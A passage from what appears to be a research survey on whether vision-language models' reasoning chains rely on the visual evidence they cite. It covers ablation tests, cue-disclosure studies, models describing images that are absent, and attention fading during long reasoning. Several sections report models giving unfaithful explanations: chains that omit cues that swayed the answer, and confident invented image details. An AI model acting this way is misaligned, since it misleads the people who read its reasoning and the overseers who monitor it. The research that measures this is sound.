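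The two corruptions also differ in strength. The altered text names a specific wrong option from the question, whereas a crop from the wrong place usually shows nothing that favors any option. A closer visual counterpart to the altered text would be a crop in which the umbrella is black. Altering the text had the larger effect, but DeepEyes still answered 145 questions correctly, compared with 170 before the change, so it kept most of its correct answers even when the chain supported a wrong one.

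Liu and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic probe, not strict causal identification, and they applied it only to models with seven billion parameters. They also propose a reward for crops that contain enough evidence to answer the question.

Whether a crop was necessary depends on what the model could already see. *$R^2$* (2026) instructs annotators labeling crops to consider what a careful reader could make out in the original image and earlier crops. A crop is necessary if it makes a relevant detail distinguishable that was hard to resolve before, and redundant if the decisive content was already clear. Neither a correct answer nor a correctly placed crop is enough for the label "necessary". The labels record annotators' judgments about what is visible in the image and don't test the model, but the distinction explains how accurate crops can have almost no effect.

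### The cite gap

A stricter test removes the cited evidence from the original input, so the model cannot find it there. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) did this with models that answer questions about videos. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, to write reasoning chains in which every step contains a sub-question, an intermediate answer, a time span and a bounding box. A program can then identify exactly which parts of the video the model cited.

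The model receives each video as 16 frames and runs three times. In the first run, it sees the unaltered frames, and the program records the regions it cites. In the second, black boxes cover those regions. In the third, the control, black boxes of the same size cover random positions on the same frames. The model writes a new reasoning chain in each run, but the test uses only the answer.

Let S be the set of questions that the model answered correctly in the first run. The flip rate f is the share of these answers that become wrong, and the cite gap Δ is the difference between the two flip rates:

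f_cited = (number of answers in S that become wrong when the cited regions are black) / |S|

Δ = f_cited − f_control

Blacking out any part of an image can change a model's answer, so the test needs a control that blacks out regions the model did not cite. If 97 of 1,000 correct answers flip when the cited regions are blacked out and 45 flip when other regions are, only the difference of 52 answers, or 5.2 percentage points, is evidence that the cited regions matter more than others. This difference, the cite gap, can never exceed the flip rate for the cited regions, so a low flip rate there limits the dependence any control could reveal. The method needs no annotations because the regions come from the model's own output.

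The researchers used two benchmarks. CLEVRER consists of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, and they built correct training chains from its exact records of every object. NExT-QA consists of real videos, such as one of a baby crawling toward a dog. For these, a larger model wrote the training chains and an object detector supplied the boxes. The table pools the results of several models. Flip rates are in percent, and differences were computed before rounding.

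| What the black boxes cover | Benchmark | Flip rate | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes | CLEVRER | 9.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Cited boxes | NExT-QA | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Named entities, on all frames | NExT-QA | 10.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Annotated decisive objects, on all frames | CLEVRER | 56.3 | 6.7 | 49.5 |

On CLEVRER, covering the cited boxes flipped 2.2 times as many answers as covering other regions, a difference of about 500 out of 9,403 correct answers. On NExT-QA, it flipped only 1.1 times as many, a difference of about 60 out of 20,666. The 95 percent interval for the NExT-QA gap runs from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but tiny.

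Checking where the boxes were placed would not have revealed this difference. On CLEVRER, 76 to 78 percent of the cited boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object they named, except in a model trained only on NExT-QA chains, where the figure was 15 percent. On NExT-QA, 60 to 62 percent of boxes overlapped this well with a detector's box for the named entity, compared with 17 to 19 percent of random boxes of the same size. This second check is lenient because the detector belongs to the same family as the one that supplied the training boxes. One of the researchers examined 301 steps by hand and found the box on the named entity in only 52 percent. Misplaced boxes do not explain the small gap, because it ranged from −0.1 to 1.1 points across the five models even where every box matched the detector's.

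Another possible explanation is that the models hardly used the NExT-QA videos. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy checked this with a blind test that made every frame black, which flipped 29 percent of the correct answers on NExT-QA and 48 percent on CLEVRER. The gap between the benchmarks remains among these flipped answers, which evidently depended on the video. Covering the cited boxes flipped 4.5 percent of them on NExT-QA, compared with 3.9 percent for the control, and 12.4 percent on CLEVRER, compared with 5.7 percent for the control.

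The answer format lowers the NExT-QA rates somewhat. The models answered "yes" or "no" to each option separately, and "no" was correct for four of every five options. Covering part of a video rarely changes a correct "no" to a "yes". But the gap was only 0.7 points even on the options where "yes" was correct.

### Evidence that appears on many frames

The better explanation is that the same evidence appears in many frames. A reasoning chain on NExT-QA typically cites two frames, but the detector found the named entities in 14 of the 16 frames on average. If the model cites a dog in two frames and black boxes cover it there, the dog is still visible in about twelve others.

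Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore added an entity-track test. A detector searches all 16 frames for everything named in the chain, and black boxes cover every match as well as the cited boxes. The control places boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames. Covering the named objects flipped 10.2 percent of correct answers, against 5.5 percent for the control. On the options for which "yes" was correct, the rates were 18.0 and 7.6 percent. The answers thus depended far more on the named objects than on the cited boxes alone. Covering the decisive objects on all frames of the CLEVRER videos flipped 56.3 percent, but this test requires annotations of which objects are decisive.

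A small cite gap can mean that the model does not use the cited box, or that it uses the box but finds the same content elsewhere when the box is blacked out. The new chains generated with the cited boxes blacked out suggest the second explanation. On NExT-QA, only 14 to 17 percent of their steps cited the covered region again, compared with 52 to 55 percent when the black boxes were placed elsewhere. Most steps instead cited another place on the same frame.

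Redundancy may not be the whole explanation. If it were, the cite gap should grow when the citations cover more of the frames showing the entity, but it grew clearly in only one of five models. The training chains probably contributed. Each chain appeared once with the correct option and once with a wrong one, so its steps favored neither answer. In a sample of 100 training chains, 92 only located and described things. The trained models' chains have a similar weakness. In a sample of 100, the steps supported the model's verdict in 50 of the 79 cases where it was right (63%) and 13 of the 21 where it was wrong (62%), so a supporting chain did not indicate that the answer was correct.

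A large cite gap shows that a chain points to pixels the answer needs, but not that the model reached its answer through the chain. On CLEVRER, models that wrote no chain depended on the annotated evidence about as much as models that did. The control can also be too weak, since a random box in a sparse scene mostly covers empty floor. For the model trained only on NExT-QA chains, the gap on CLEVRER was 3.0 points overall but 0.7 when the control box covered another object. The gap persisted for the other four models under this stricter control.

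Training can shrink the cite gap without changing which evidence matters most. Reinforcement learning reduced one model's gap on CLEVRER from 8.9 to 4.2 points by roughly halving both flip rates, from 16.5 and 7.7 percent to 7.8 and 3.6 percent. Their ratio stayed at a little over 2. The model had become less sensitive to black boxes of any kind, so researchers should report both flip rates along with the difference.

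All these models had two or three billion parameters, and the NExT-QA results come from one base model. It is an open question whether much larger models depend more closely on the boxes they cite.

A single image can also contain redundant information. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) randomly removed 75 percent of the image tokens and found almost no change in accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present. A large object covers many tokens, so a model can recognize it from those that remain. A test that covers only part of an object may therefore show little dependence even when the model relies on that object.

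Flip rates also miss changes that are too small to alter the answer. *Evidence-RL* (2026) removes a region, measures how much the log-likelihood of the answer falls, and compares this drop with the drops from removing other regions of the same size. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.60 without the cited region and to 0.85 without a comparable one. The answer is "red" in all three cases, so neither removal counts as a flip. But the log-likelihood falls by ln(0.90/0.60) ≈ 0.41 without the cited region and by ln(0.90/0.85) ≈ 0.06 without the comparable one, a difference of about 0.35. *Evidence-RL* also intervenes on the visual tokens after the merger step instead of on the pixels, which avoids some of the side effects of covering a region with a black box.

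*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) uses human decisions as a benchmark for how selectively a model should respond to missing evidence. The researchers took driving videos that end in a collision and removed the object that caused the accident, irrelevant objects, or patches of background from the frames before impact. People changed their driving decisions much more often when the cause of the accident was missing. Most VLMs changed theirs about equally often in all three conditions, so their decisions were sensitive to changes in the image but not especially to the object that caused the accident.

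### Whether the chain mentions a misleading cue

The tests so far remove evidence that the model cites. Researchers can also add a cue that should not matter and, if it changes the answer, check whether the chain mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) prefer this approach in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They argue that editing a chain puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and that tests that do this assume the chain alone determines the answer, although some hidden factor could shape both the chain and the answer.

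One test uses 100 questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual perception, that ask which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. Each question has two versions, one where a cue favors the correct answer and one where it favors the wrong answer. Some cues are textual, such as a hint naming an option, asterisks around an option or the order of the options. Others are visual, such as a hint written into the image, a thicker box around one object or a swap of the objects' left and right positions. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how strongly the cue influences the model.

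The researchers kept only the cues whose influence was statistically significant by McNemar's test for paired questions. For these cues, they examined the cases where the model was right when the cue helped and wrong when it misled. GPT-4.1 then sorted the chains by whether they openly relied on the cue, mentioned it but dismissed it, or never mentioned it.

Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, disclosed the cues far more often than the others, whose rate was close to zero however strong the influence. Even these reasoning models disclosed visual cues less often than textual ones. They mentioned hints fairly often, but almost never the thickness of a box or the objects' left and right positions. (OpenAI supplied only a summary of o4-mini's chain, which may have omitted some mentions.)

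Some chains did not mention the cue but still contained a warning sign, an abrupt switch from correct reasoning to the wrong answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call these chains inconsistent and suggest monitoring for them. But such switches were less common with visual cues, which the chains were also least likely to mention.

Two older image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA, allowed a test with cues that were already in the images. In Waterbirds, the model must decide whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and the background can mislead it. In CelebA, it must decide whether a person has blond hair, and the person's gender can mislead it because blond hair is more common among the women in the collection. The table gives, in percent, the disclosure rate and the accuracy when the cue agrees with the correct answer and when it conflicts with it.

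| Model | Waterbirds: agrees / conflicts | Disclosed | CelebA: agrees / conflicts | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 / 64 | 76 | 91 / 88 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 97 / 49 | 41 | 94 / 88 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 96 / 85 | 87 | 93 / 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 / 90 | 70 | 92 / 87 | 0 |

Across all twelve models, the disclosure rate was 41 to 94 percent on Waterbirds and at most 1 percent on CelebA. Gender had less influence on Qwen2.5-VL-7B than the background did, but the difference in influence was small for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy gap was 7 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA, yet its disclosure rates were 70 and 0 percent. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when using it seems reasonable. A lake behind a bird is a sensible clue, whereas a person's gender is a poor reason for naming a hair color. If this is right, reasoning chains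 are least informative about the influences that users would most want to know about.

Disclosure can also overstate a cue's influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chains on Waterbirds often named the background as a reason, although a conflicting background lowered its accuracy by only 7 points. The images do not come in matched pairs, so nobody can tell which individual answers the background changed. A chain may name a cue as one reason among several even when the answer would have been the same without it.

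### Explanations of chest X-rays

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to medicine in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. They modified the text or the image in questions about chest X-rays and scored the explanations of six VLMs on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether the explanation identifies what influenced the answer) and confidence.

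A study with four radiologists measured how well the automated scores match expert judgment. It used Kendall's tau-b, which compares two rankings of the same explanations. Tau-b is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a value of τ means that the rankings agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs.

| Score | Kendall's tau-b | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
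|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.670 | 84 percent |
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 | 69 percent |
| Confidence | 0.091 | 55 percent |

The confidence score, which rates the tone of the explanation, is thus barely better than chance at reproducing the radiologists' order. Moll and colleagues advise caution with it. All three values fell within the range of agreement among the radiologists, so at least some radiologists agreed with each other about tone no better than the score agreed with them. The problem may therefore lie partly in the concept of confidence as well as in the automated score.

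Attribution is the best-supported score, and it was low for every group of models. Proprietary models scored 25.0 percent and open models 1.4 percent, although some open models answered just as accurately. The difference in clinical fidelity was much smaller (36.1 versus 31.7 percent). As in the study by Balasubramanian and colleagues, text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did. Moll and colleagues also found that an explanation could acknowledge an inserted cue and still not be grounded in the X-ray, so disclosure and visual support need separate tests.

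### Answers given without an image

The most drastic intervention is to leave out the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as one about the type of fracture in an X-ray, and sent them to models with no image attached. A model should point out that the image is missing. The frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the prompts included additional instructions commonly used in evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage.

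The invented details were specific, including license plates and expiration dates. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, it tended to diagnose disease, often urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed, the model could therefore give an alarming diagnosis, and nothing in the text would show that it had received no image.

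Four frontier models also kept, on average, 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8 percent) correctly without the images and 61.5 percent with them, so it kept 71 percent of its accuracy. Random guessing among five options would give 20 percent. Subtracting that from both figures lowers the share kept to about 57 percent, which is still high for a test of vision.

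Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the frontier models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of models given the X-rays. This shows that a model can infer many answers from the wording of the questions. But this model had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from that one benchmark, so the result does not show that VLMs exploit the wording in the same way when they have the image.

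Without the images, GPT-5.1 scored lower on the same questions when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Benchmark designers often use such guesses to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they probably underestimate how many there are.

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Applied with three models, it removed 74 to 77 percent of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Many of these removals may be due to lucky guesses, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of the questions even if every question required the image. The filter also keeps only questions that every model gets wrong without the image, which may explain why GPT-5.1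 scored 15.4 percent on the cleaned MicroVQA, less than random guessing would. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores serve only to compare the models involved, and they do not claim that models never use images.

A model may behave differently with an image than without one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the same behavior when the image is present. They labeled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model had objected when the image was missing. They then paired differently worded versions of the same question, with the same image, whose responses had opposite labels. On radiology questions, a simple classifier identified the label from the model's internal activity 72 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.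 A classifier given the difference in activity between the two versions in a pair was right 96 to 97 percent of the time.

The model's internal state thus carries information about the label, but the label is only a proxy for whether the model used the image. If a model reads an answer from the image but could also have guessed it correctly from the text, its response would still count as mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages come from both habits learned from text and a false internal picture that the model treats as real, but they leave a causal test to future work.

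A missing or blank image is also easier to detect than a wrong one. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples, some with unrelated images and some with blank images or noise. The models gave unsupported answers at rates of 57.3 to 75.0 percent. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten base models to refuse when the image does not fit the question. Training reduced the share of unsupported answers from 45.0–88.2 percent to 2.9–18.1 percent, but the models also began to refuse some valid questions. The trained models no longer answered questions about blank images. Their remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question, such as another patient's scan.

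## Whether longer reasoning weakens attention to the image

Many researchers suspect that a VLM relies less on the image the longer it reasons. The image stays in the context, but the chain of thought adds hundreds or thousands of text tokens beside it. The model may then rely more and more on its own text and fill in details from language priors instead of the image. For example, it might correctly count three red mugs in its second sentence but write about "the four mugs" in its thirtieth, because mugs often come in sets of four. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) uses the common name "visual forgetting" for this effect.

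Most of the evidence consists of attention measurements taken while the model writes. Researchers need other experiments to show that the answer depends less on the image, or that the length of the reasoning is the cause.

### The image's share of attention

The layers of a language model contain attention heads, which combine information from earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. A head gives each earlier token j a match score sⱼ and converts the scores into attention weights:

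aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n))

The weights aⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all n tokens, where vⱼ is a vector the head computes from token j. The image's share of attention is the sum of the weights on the image tokens, usually averaged over heads and layers.

This share can fall even if the scores of the image tokens never change. Suppose the terms exp(sⱼ) add up to 40 for the image tokens and 60 for the instructions and question. The image's share is then 0.40. If the model writes a chain whose tokens add another 100, the image's share falls to 40 out of 200, or 0.20. Some decline therefore follows from arithmetic in any model that attends to its own text.

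Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) stated this hypothesis early on, in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*. They compared a reasoning model with a counterpart without reasoning training. The reasoning model gave the image a smaller share of its attention, especially in the deeper layers, and the share fell further when they made the model reason for longer. *Remember-R1* (2026) reports that attention to the image declined over the reasoning steps on two benchmarks, both in a base model and in a version trained to keep using the image, though the training slowed the decline.

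The studies differ on where the attention goes. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared attention to image, instruction and system tokens and found that it shifted to the user's instructions. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that attention in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking shifted to the model's own reasoning, which fits the hypothesis better. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) also found that the final answer's tokens gave most of their attention to the reasoning chain and less than 0.04 to the image.

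*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the 30 percent of tokens with the lowest visual attention were hallucinated markedly more often than the rest. The paper describes this as a statistical association, and a token's position in the description could explain it. Descriptions tend to start with the most conspicuous objects, so later tokens may be wrong more often because they concern harder details, and a smaller share of their attention would go to the image in any case.

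### Why attention is weak evidence of use

An image token with a small attention weight can still have a large effect, because the attention head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, which may be long. If an image token has a weight of 0.04 and a value vector 30 times as long as the others, it contributes more to the output than all the remaining tokens together.

Image information can also reach the answer indirectly. In the models that Lv and colleagues examined, the question comes after the image, so the question's tokens can absorb information from the image in the early layers. Later tokens may then receive this information by attending to the question. They may also receive image information by attending to earlier reasoning that describes the image correctly. A model whose attention shifts from image tokens to text tokens may therefore still be using information from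 the image.

Lv and colleagues found visual attention close to zero in almost all layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. Yet when the same model captioned photographs, it included 75 percent of the objects present, which it could hardly have done without using the image.

Even a large attention weight shows only that a head drew on a region, not that the model extracted the relevant detail. Models can attend to an object and still misreport it after someone inserts a false statement into the reasoning chain.

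### Two failures inside the network

Lv and colleagues call attention weights "diffuse and non-causal", so they also used token activation maps. To make a map, they multiplied the model's internal vector at each image position by the vector that represents a particular output word. A high value means that this part of the image supports the word. When a model correctly mentioned a cake in a photograph, both its attention and the activation map for "cake" highlighted the cake. When it invented a purple bus, the activation for "purple" was scattered across the picture.

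They applied both maps to the image pairs of SPD-Faith Bench, in which the model has to find what changed, and identified two failures. In perceptual blindness, the model does not attend to the region that changed. In one example, it called two pictures the same although the furniture had been swapped, and neither map highlighted that area. In perception-reasoning dissociation, the model attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. In one example, its attention covered the food items that differed between two pictures, yet it wrote that they were identical.

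The second example shows that directing more attention to the region would not necessarily help. Lv and colleagues also regard it as definitive proof that the model ignored valid visual signals, but the model may have attended to the food without encoding the difference, in which case it had no valid signal to ignore.

One explanation for perceptual blindness is that attention to the image fades during reasoning. In Qwen2.5-VL, the early layers attended mostly to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context). The image's share of attention then declined over the reasoning steps, more steeply on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images.

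For contradictory answers, they looked at how each layer changes the model's internal vector x. A layer first adds the output of its attention heads and then the output of a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each token separately:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

(Both steps also rescale their input, which these formulas omit.) The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the internal vectors from the model's responses to the "same" and "different" questions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the two answers were consistent, the similarity averaged over 0.95 in the examples they show. When the model answered yes to both questions, the similarity dropped to about 0.83 in the middle and deep layers.

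The attention step changed the vectors about equally in both groups, but the FFN step changed them more when the answers contradicted each other. Earlier research found that FFNs store much of what a language model has learned from text, so Lv and colleagues conclude that the FFNs bias the model toward language priors when the visual evidence is weak.

This is plausible, but the comparison shows only a correlation. If one response lists differences and the other calls the pictures identical, the model has processed two conflicting texts, and its internal vectors would diverge regardless of what caused the conflict. A better test is to change the FFN's contribution and measure the effect, which Lv and colleagues' proposed remedy does in a limited way.

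### SAGE

The remedy, SAGE, modifies the model's computation while it writes and needs no training. It has three stages.

The first increases attention to the image. In the early layers, SAGE replaces the attention weights A with

A = (1 + α) A_vis + (1 − α) A_sys + A_prompt

where the three terms are the weights on the image, the system prompt and the user's prompt, and α is 0.1. If their shares are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, they become 0.22, 0.45 and 0.30. In deeper layers, the increase depends on how fast attention to the image is falling:

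α_t = α₀ + f(δ_t), with δ_t = (μ_t − μ_{t−1}) / μ_{t−1}

Here μ_t is the average weight on an image token at step t. If it falls from 0.0010 to 0.0008, δ_t is −0.2, and the function f turns this drop into a stronger boost.

The second stage weakens the FFN when it seems to work against the attention heads. SAGE takes the vectors that the two steps add, converts each into a probability distribution with the softmax function, and computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

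D = KL(softmax(Δ_attn) ‖ softmax(Δ_ffn))

When the divergence D is high, SAGE multiplies the FFN's output by β = 0.9 before adding it. High divergence is only an indirect sign of a conflict between image and language priors, because the two steps do different jobs and may differ for harmless reasons.

The third stage compares predictions with and without the apparent evidence. SAGE finds the regions that stand out in both the attention map and the token activation map, covers them and runs the model on the altered image as well. It then adjusts each token's score, or logit:

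L_final = L_main + η · max(0, L_main − L_aux)

L_main is the score with the original image, L_aux is the score with the covered image, and η is 0.5. Suppose the model is about to name the color of a mug. With the original image, "red" scores 4.5 and "blue" scores 4.0. With the mug covered, "red" still scores 4.5, but "blue" drops to 2.0. The score for "blue" therefore rises to 4.0 + 0.5 × (4.0 − 2.0) = 5.0, while "red" stays at 4.5, and the model outputs "blue". This works only if the maps highlight the right region. In a case of perceptual blindness, SAGE would cover the wrong part of the image.

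The gains on SPD-Faith Bench were modest. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores, in percent, for difference reasoning faithfulness (DRF) and for consistency, which compares the differences the model describes in response to the two opposite questions.

| Method | Consistency | DRF |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| Zoom-Refine, the best earlier method tested | 39.7 | 31.5 |
| SAGE | 43.8 | 33.7 |

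Even with SAGE, about two thirds of the differences that the model described did not exist.

Lv and colleagues also added the stages one at a time. The first two, which act on fading attention and the FFNs, together raised consistency from 38.2 to 40.3. The third, the comparison with the covered image, raised it to 43.8 and so accounted for most of the improvement. The split might be different if they had added the stages in another order, but this result gives little reason to think that fading attention is the main cause of the errors.

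### Tasks on which reasoning helps or hurts

If visual forgetting matters in practice, reasoning should do more harm on tasks that depend on visual detail. Jin and colleagues tested this by comparing direct and chain-of-thought answers from 14 models without special reasoning training, on twelve kinds of task. These are the average changes for six of those kinds of task.

| Task | Change with a chain of thought (%) |
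|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8 |
| Locating a described object | −4.6 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | +6.1 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that writing out reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. In mathematics and science, much of the work is calculation after a basic reading of the image, so writing it out helps. Counting a few objects or locating one gives a model little to usefully write out, and each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake.

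Jin and colleagues also divided reasoning models' chains of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark expressions of doubt about the reading of the image and about the reasoning. Doubts about the reasoning peaked in the middle, while doubts about the image became steadily rarer. A person solving a geometry problem would also study the diagram first and calculate later, so this pattern alone is not a fault. More worryingly, when the researchers obscured the crucial part of an image with a mosaic, the chains contained more doubts about the image, but the models seldom declined to answer.

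Spatial questions are a good test because they require both careful perception and some reasoning. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that asking for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by an average of 3 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.7 to 59.7 percent. Of eight reasoning models built on it, only one beat 62.7 percent, by 0.6 points. Six of the eight scored higher when told to answer directly, but by less than 2 points.

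In a further test, the researchers replaced every image with a plain gray one and added the correct option, "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4 percent of the time when answering directly, but only 43.4 percent of the time after writing a reasoning chain. One of the reasoning models chose it 5.6 percent of the time. Writing a chain evidently made the models more likely to answer without evidence. Forgetting the image cannot explain this result, because the gray images contained no information about the answer.

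The effect was much weaker in OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored 69.0 percent with a chain and 69.7 percent without one, while GPT-4o scored half a point higher with a chain. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that conciseness helps, because GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per chain, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. But the visible text may be only part of the reasoning, and the "direct" answers may have followed hidden reasoning.

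### Changing the length of the chain

Comparing long chains with short ones is misleading if models write more about harder questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore changed the length themselves. They sorted a model's responses into long and short ones, computed the average internal vector S for each group in every layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing:

S_steered = S + α (S_long − S_short)

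A positive α produces longer chains, and a negative α produces shorter ones. The paper also tries limiting the number of tokens and appending the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

With all three methods, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the reasoning got longer. The best length was greater for mathematical questions than for perception questions. Removing the content of the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy on both, so reasoning does harm only when there is too much of it.

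This is better evidence than a plain correlation, but the steering may change more than response length. The long responses probably came from harder questions, so the vector may also make the model behave as if the question were hard. Liu, Xu and colleagues also compared existing models. Of six models with seven billion parameters, the two with the shortest reasoning chains on perception questions had the highest accuracy (62.3 and 63.3 percent), and the two with the longest had the lowest (59.2 and 55.7 percent). But the last two were also the only ones that had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers describe their conclusions as observational, and all their models derive from Qwen2.5-VL.

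### Measuring dependence with SAFE

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured dependence on the image without using attention. Their method, SAFE, runs the model once with the image and once with the image's features set to zero, and compares the probabilities of a token w:

Δ_t(w) = log P(w | with image) − log P(w | without image)

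A value near zero means the token was about equally likely without the image. For descriptions of 30 photographs, LLaVA-1.5's average fell from 0.39 in the first half of the text to 0.07 in the second, and the average for Shikra, another older model, fell from 1.13 to 0.41. In terms of probabilities, the image made LLaVA's tokens about 1.5 times as likely in the first half but only 1.07 times as likely in the second.

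This is direct evidence that later tokens depend less on the image, but it doesn't show that the model neglects the image. Once a description mentions a red mug on a shelf, the text alone makes a second mention of "mug" likely, so Δ falls even if the whole description is accurate. The evidence also comes from descriptions rather than reasoning chains.

Δ was a weak predictor of errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.588 for detecting hallucinated objects. This is the probability that Δ ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated token as less grounded than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. They describe two simpler measures as worse, the model's uncertainty (0.380) and its confidence (0.401). But an AUROC below 0.5 means a measure tends to rank tokens in the wrong order, and reversing these two rankings would give 0.620 and 0.599, both slightly better than Δ.

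SAFE also uses Δ to correct the text. It averages Δ over the last five tokens, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and penalizes candidates that score below 0.3. The penalty weakens as the text grows, although dependence on the image is lowest toward the end. On MMHal-Bench, SAFE raised LLaVA-1.5's score to 3.55, compared with 1.69 for the best earlier method, but the benchmark has only 96 open-ended questions and GPT is the only judge. In photo captions, SAFE produced 16.0 hallucinated tokens per hundred, compared with 16.2 for ordinary beam search, and required roughly twice the computation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues claim only an association between Δ and hallucination, not a causal mechanism.

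### Filler text and a second copy of the image

If a longer context weakened the model's attention to the image, filler text should lower accuracy as much as a chain of thought does, and showing the image again should restore it. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested both predictions on 2,850 two-option spatial questions. The filler text was neutral prose as long as the model's own chain of thought. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the eight models.

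| Model | Direct answer | After a chain | After filler | After a chain and the image again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 | 67.2 | 74.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 87.6 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.9 |

Both predictions failed. The filler changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, and the second copy of the image recovered at most 0.8 points of the loss. The content of the chain did the damage, not its length. (The filler had to stand in a separate turn of the conversation. Placed directly before the answer, it cost one model 9.3 points because it shifted the model's preference between the option letters.)

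These chains had at most 512 tokens, and the one reasoning model in the test averaged about 300, so the experiment does not rule out forgetting in chains of several thousand tokens. The size of the loss depends on the questions. Much of it came from a set of drawings in which the front shape is always the larger one. Without that set, only three of the eight models showed a significant loss, and one showed a gain.

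Zhang also tested six frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on drawings of overlapping shapes that were hard to tell apart. Writing out the reasoning did not make any model significantly worse at judging which shape was in front, and it made GPT-6 Astra better. Most of these models reason in hidden text even when they answer directly, so the comparison does not show how they would do without any reasoning.

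In the open models, dependence on the image fell at particular sentences in the chain. Zhang paired each drawing with a twin in which the other shape was in front, swapped the two partway through the chain, and measured the effect on the model's answer. For questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly with and without a chain, swapping the drawings just before the first true statement about which shape was in front moved the probability of the answer by 47.1 points. Swapping them just after that statement moved it by 26.9 points, and swapping them two sentences later moved it by 7.8.

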